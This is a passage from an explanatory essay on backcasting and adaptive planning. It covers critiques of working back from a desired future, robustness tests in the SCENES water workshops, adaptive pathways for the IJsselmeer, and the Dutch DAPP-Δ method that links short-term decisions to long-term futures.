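Some defenders of backcasting would object to judging feasibility by history at all. Dreborg recommended backcasting for cases where dominant trends are part of the problem, and a planner who assumes that change can happen only as fast as it has in the past brings those trends back into the plan. In *Looking backward to the future*, Bendor, Eriksson and Pargman (2020) call foresight that relies exclusively on precedent "notoriously erroneous". They still think the past is useful, especially if people ask how it could have gone differently. For example, the gas network in the imaginary city would look less inevitable to residents who knew that the council had once nearly chosen district heating.

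When Jakhmola and colleagues tested their own method, the results gave some support to both sides. Using data only up to 2015, their middle projection for 2023 was 7.8% of global electricity from onshore wind and 4.8% from solar. The actual shares were 7% and 5.3%, so careful use of precedent gave a good projection over eight years. But a standard S-curve fitted to the global data gave solar only 1.5%, and anyone using it to test a 5% target would have wrongly judged that target unrealistic. Many backcasts also depend on some kind of break with past trends, and Jakhmola and colleagues acknowledge that their method, which is based on those trends, cannot capture sudden breaks such as those that follow geopolitical upheavals.

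Relying on an unprecedented rate of change can be risky. If all the carbon capture projects in the first wave of plans had gone ahead, the world would have the capacity to capture about 0.27 billion tonnes a year instead of 0.04 billion. It seems fair for a backcasting study to propose such a rate if it explains what would be different this time and who would bring that about.

### After the workshop

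Researchers can also check what came of completed projects. Before Quist's study, most evaluators had looked at participants' learning or at the process soon after a project ended, though one had returned to projects in the Dutch Sustainable Technology Development programme after three years. Quist wanted to know what remained after five to ten years. He chose three Dutch cases, on new protein foods, household nutrition and the multiple use of rural land, and interviewed people about the projects and what followed.

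Quist reports that backcasting projects differed considerably in how much follow-up they had achieved after five or ten years. A project can therefore have effects long after the last workshop, but planners cannot count on them. Quist was himself involved in this kind of work, having worked on meat alternatives for the Dutch programme and later conducted a backcasting project on household nutrition.

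Follow-up to a backcast, such as a new research programme or a partnership between firms, shows that people acted, but it is weaker evidence than reaching the desired future, which may still be decades away. It is also hard to tell what would have happened without the backcast. A meat substitute might sell well because a workshop brought the right companies together, or because of a livestock disease that no participant had considered.

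## Planning for more than one future and more than one route

An unforeseen event can help a pathway, as a livestock disease might help meat substitutes, but it can also derail one. Critics of backcasting say that a single route to a single end point is brittle. It depends on conditions outside the planner's control and leaves no alternative when they change. In the imaginary city that wants to replace its gas boilers, the pathway might need cheap electricity, low interest rates and a national subsidy that survives the next few elections, none of which the city council decides.

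Suppose, for illustration, that each of the three conditions has an 80% chance of holding, independently of the others. The chance that all three hold is then 0.8³, or about 51%. If the city also prepares a second route, district heating, with three equally likely conditions of its own, the chance that at least one route stays open rises to 1 − 0.49², or about 76%. The second route helps less if it shares a condition with the first. If both need low interest rates, for example, the chance is 0.8 × (1 − 0.36²), or about 70%.

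In *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013) argue that static plans are likely to fail if the future differs from what the planners assumed. They criticize static plans in general, and list backcasting among the approaches that can help people design more flexible ones.

The management consultant Dave Snowden raised a more basic objection in a 2012 blog post. Backcasting starts from a final purpose, he wrote, but like forecasting it "assumes causality". He does not develop the point, but it may matter because someone who works back from 2050 has to assume, as a forecaster would, that a subsidy will attract installers and that more installers will bring down prices. If people can see what caused what only after the event, backcasting is no more reliable than forecasting. Snowden accepts that scientists and engineers can often judge objectively whether the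 steps in an energy plan are feasible, even if nobody knows how to win political support for them. His objection therefore applies more strongly to a pathway's politics than to its engineering.

Defenders can reply that many studies already include several visions or pathways, such as the three scenarios in the Dutch transport study. Van der Voorn, Quist and Loorbach (2026), in *Advancing backcasting for transformative water management*, describe backcasting as a way to generate multiple pathways while allowing for developments that might weaken them. This is a fair answer to the claim that backcasting always produces one route. But several visions can still depend on the same outside conditions, especially if people choose the visions they like. Van Vliet and Kok warn that unpleasant futures may then drop out of the analysis. They also mention a South African study in which researchers developed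 exploratory scenarios but did not use them when working back from their goals.

### One goal in four futures

The scenario planners in SCENES tried to solve this problem by testing the same end point against four exploratory scenarios for 2050. In Economy First, markets are liberal, innovation spreads quickly and water use rises. Policy Rules relies on European regulation, which works poorly until after 2030, when the effects of climate change become severe and the public starts to support the rules. In Fortress Europe, fear leads Europe to close its borders and exploit its own resources to become self-sufficient. In Sustainability Eventually, extreme events and strict early measures lead, after a long transition, to local government and low water consumption.

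The participants had developed these stories at earlier workshops, but now had to treat them as fixed and work back from the same end point within each one. A group in the Fortress Europe scenario might have to work out how to clean up a river when the government cared mainly about food and security. Actions that turned up in every backcast counted as robust. In some cases the participants also accepted actions that were missing from some backcasts but could be effective in all the scenarios.

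The scenarios influenced the backcasts. Among backcasts with detailed records, those for Fortress Europe had an average of 11.7 obstacles, compared with 6.8 for Policy Rules. Economic strategies, such as pollution taxes, were most common in Economy First. One strategy recorded under Fortress Europe was the "introduction of a strong dictatorship", which shows that an action can help reach the end point in a particular future and still be a very bad idea.

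Van Vliet and Kok report 59 robust strategies from the ten cases, with between two and 12 in each case where researchers looked for them. No strategy was robust in all ten. Financial measures such as taxes and subsidies appeared in six cases, and integrated legislation and awareness-raising in five each. When the researchers compared these shared strategies in detail, they found only rather general similarities, because the kind of tax and its purpose differed from place to place. Such differences are unsurprising, since the Baltic cases were mostly about pollution and the Mediterranean ones about drought. The 59 also include similar strategies from different cases, and one entry, "charismatic leader", would be hard to fund.

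A more serious weakness is that most of these strategies were tested against only some of the scenarios. Three of the ten cases covered all four, but in one of those, on the river Tisza, each group used only two. Two other cases produced a single backcast because time was short and the participants wanted to work only with the Sustainability Eventually scenario, which they saw as the only desirable future. One of these two groups discussed whether its strategies would work in the other three scenarios, while the second did not study robustness. An action that works in two scenarios may well be useful, but two scenarios are a weaker test of robustness than four.

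In the six cases with questionnaires, 88% of participants graded the workshops 4 or 5 out of 5, and 69% gave a similar score to the statement that the results were usable for river basin planning. Van Vliet and Kok attribute the lower figure partly to a lack of time, which left questions about responsibility, cost and implementation unanswered. Both figures record opinions at the end of a workshop and do not show whether the actions would work in a hostile future.

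### When the goal bends

The end point did not always stay fixed either. *Combining participative backcasting and exploratory scenario development* (Kok, van Vliet and colleagues, 2011) describes a SCENES workshop on Europe as a whole, held in Paris in January 2010. About half of the 35 participants were stakeholders, and the rest were mostly experts from the project. The groups started from the goal of sustainable management, supply and use of water, but each made it secondary to the main concern of its scenario. That concern was people's security in Fortress Europe, economic interests in Economy First, quality of life in Sustainability Eventually, and the socio-political context in Policy Rules.

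Letting each group adjust the goal to suit its scenario was realistic, since a government preoccupied with its borders would be unlikely to put lakes first, but it made the test of robustness easier to pass. The groups seem to have adjusted the scenarios too. For example, the backcast for Economy First relied on awareness-raising, which was absent from the original story.

The workshop produced 15 robust elements, among them economic instruments, agricultural reform, flood prevention and water-saving strategies. Lack of money and weak governance were also on the list because they were obstacles in all the scenarios, which is useful to know, but they are not actions anyone can carry out. The researchers looked for robust elements in three ways, and only awareness-raising emerged from all three. Kok and colleagues admit that none of the elements seems fully robust, because the timing, the source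 of money or the people responsible differed between scenarios. Only seven of the 13 stakeholders who filled in the questionnaire (54%) were satisfied with the robust strategies.

A 2010 test by Svenfelt, Engström and Höjer was more discouraging. They used questionnaires to collect actions for managing land, water and buildings, then checked them against four exploratory scenarios. According to van Vliet and Kok, the vast majority of the actions could be used only in the two scenarios with a lot of government regulation.

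The difference may be partly due to when the actions were devised. In SCENES, participants came up with actions within each scenario, so they could find some form of "financial measures" to suit any of them. Svenfelt and her co-authors tested existing actions in scenarios they had not been designed for. Their procedure is probably better for finding out whether a policy would fail if conditions changed, while the SCENES procedure is better for finding new ideas.

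### Changing route on the way

A robust action has to work whatever happens, which rules out many measures that would work well for a few decades. Adaptive pathways let planners use such measures and prepare to replace them.

The method centres on the adaptation tipping point, the condition under which a measure no longer meets its objective. A dike designed for half a metre of sea level rise reaches its tipping point when the sea has risen that far, whether in 2060 or 2110. Haasnoot and colleagues call the date when a measure reaches its tipping point its "sell-by date", which varies with the scenario. They draw the measures as lines on a diagram resembling a metro map, where terminals mark tipping points and transfer stations show which other measures planners could switch to.

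Their example is the IJsselmeer, a large lake that supplies much of the Netherlands with fresh water in dry periods. The aim was to limit water shortages to about once in ten years, and they estimated that the existing plan would achieve this for roughly 30 years. Raising the lake's spring level by 10 centimetres, which the present infrastructure allows, would be enough until 2050–2060. A rise of 60 centimetres would last until 2070–2090 and one of 1.1 metres until after 2100, but both would require changes to the regional water system. Farmers could instead switch to crops that tolerate salt or drought, which would also be enough until after 2100.

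Planners could therefore start with more efficient water use, raise the lake slightly when that is no longer enough, and choose later between a much higher lake and different crops. Haasnoot and colleagues think people with quite different political outlooks could agree on the first step. But the later choice stays open only if the government acts now. It might have to control building outside the dikes, for example, so that houses there could cope with a higher lake.

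Planners also need a signal that it is time to switch. Peak river flows are a poor signal because they vary so much naturally that a trend is hard to detect. Sea level and land use change more gradually and are easier to follow. The signal must come well before the tipping point because most measures take time to put in place.

The dates are rough. Haasnoot and colleagues report in the same paper that newer model results suggested the existing plan could meet the once-in-ten-years target for about 50 years instead of 30. An error of 20 years does less harm in an adaptive plan than in a fixed one, if planners follow the signals rather than the original dates.

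Haasnoot and colleagues simplified the case considerably and present it as an illustration. It shows that planners can draw such a map, but not that having one leads to better results for a country. They quote a 1993 warning by Dewar and others that no short-term result can prove that a planning method works. Watching one plan over many years cannot prove it either, unless there is a competing plan to compare it with. Testing a Dutch national water plan this way would require a comparable country following a different plan.

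### The case against small steps

Adaptive planning, by contrast, can be criticised for changing too little. Van der Voorn and colleagues argue that incremental adaptation can reinforce path dependence. Each improvement to the present system gives people another reason to keep it. If the imaginary city renews its gas pipes one street at a time, abandoning the network may never look sensible.

The Eastern Scheldt storm surge barrier, in the southwest of the Netherlands, shows how this could happen. The Dutch Delta Programme reports that a study completed in 2025 examined how the barrier would cope with continued sea level rise. It found that engineers could strengthen the barrier, raise the dikes or change when the barrier closes. All three are reasonable ways to keep people safe while keeping the barrier.

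In their 2026 paper, Van der Voorn and colleagues want planners to start from a future that differs fundamentally from the present, so that small steps have a direction. In 2012, Van der Voorn, Quist and another colleague had already combined backcasting with adaptive management, in which people keep revising policies as they learn from the results. Backcasting adds short-, medium- and long-term goals, and adaptive management leaves room to change how planners reach them. Van der Voorn and colleagues concede in the 2026 paper that this combination did not do enough to tie short-term actions to the desired long-term change.

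### Looking forward and back

A newer Dutch method, DAPP-Δ, focuses on that connection. Deltares, a water research institute, developed it with the national water agency and the staff of the Delta Commissioner, who leads the Delta Programme. De Winter, ten Harmsen van der Beek and colleagues (2025) explain it in three steps in *Inzicht in de beste adaptatiebeslissingen door verbinden korte en lange termijn*.

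Analysts first draw adaptive pathways forward from the present. They then work back from a wide range of envisioned futures, with different water systems and land use, to identify the steps each one requires, their order and the minimum time they would take. Finally, they compare the two sets of paths and look for "pivotal decisions", where a choice on a forward pathway would help or block one of the envisioned futures.

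The comparison is meant to identify cases like the imaginary city's gas pipes, where a renewal due soon could rule out a future long before work on that future has to begin.

De Winter and colleagues applied the method to the southwest Netherlands, where locks and barriers built under the Delta Works programme, which began in the late 1950s, are nearing the end of their service lives. During a storm, the Maeslant barrier there can close the Nieuwe Waterweg, the shipping channel that links Rotterdam to the sea. Further south are the Volkerak locks, the largest inland shipping locks in Europe. In an analysis that looked forward from the present, decisions about the barrier and about shipping capacity at the locks seemed separate.

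Working back from the envisioned futures showed that renovating the Volkerak locks and adapting to climate change were connected. In some of those futures the Nieuwe Waterweg is permanently closed, and river water has to flow south to the sea. That affects how engineers should renovate the locks, even if their immediate problem is a queue of barges. A renovation that considered only the barges might later have to be undone, or might make closing the Nieuwe Waterweg too expensive. The analysis also showed that renovation decisions would come before decisions about climate adaptation, so maintenance engineers could settle much of the region's future before anyone had formally debated it.

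Backcasting has a more modest role here than in most of the studies critics attack. The envisioned futures are used to test present investments, so nobody has to commit to one end point. This answers much of the criticism that backcasting is brittle. Selecting the futures still involves value choices, however, and the test cannot reveal conflicts with a future that was left out.

The evidence so far comes from the method's developers, who ran workshops with government bodies and universities in 2024 and 2025. They found that the future considered most desirable at the start conflicted with the most obvious solutions to short-term problems. This is useful for planners to know, but de Winter and colleagues do not report that any government changed an investment because of it. Even if one did, it would take decades to see whether the change was wise.

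### How much change to aim for

DAPP-Δ also needs at least some futures that differ a lot from the present, or there will be few conflicts to find. Van der Voorn and colleagues have a close concern about backcasting itself. Their first worry is that people will aim for too little change, or oppose it. They also worry about poorly run studies, a shortage of resources and too little attention to justice and marginal groups. Critics who call end points unrealistic have the opposite concern, and the workshop on Lake Peipsi is an example. Both can be right, because a group may choose an easy goal if it is afraid of failure, or an impossible one if its members are enthusiasts.

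Van der Voorn and colleagues respond that stakeholders should commit to ambitious goals and that organisers should invest in stakeholders' skills. Training may help people who lack knowledge or confidence, but it will help less with a water board or a farmers' union that understands the proposal and does not want it.

Flexibility can also make ambitious changes harder to achieve. The imaginary city could keep both heat pumps and district heating as options for some years, which would protect it if electricity became expensive. But large changes need people to invest in them, and someone deciding whether to train as a heat pump installer would want to know that the city was not about to choose district heating.
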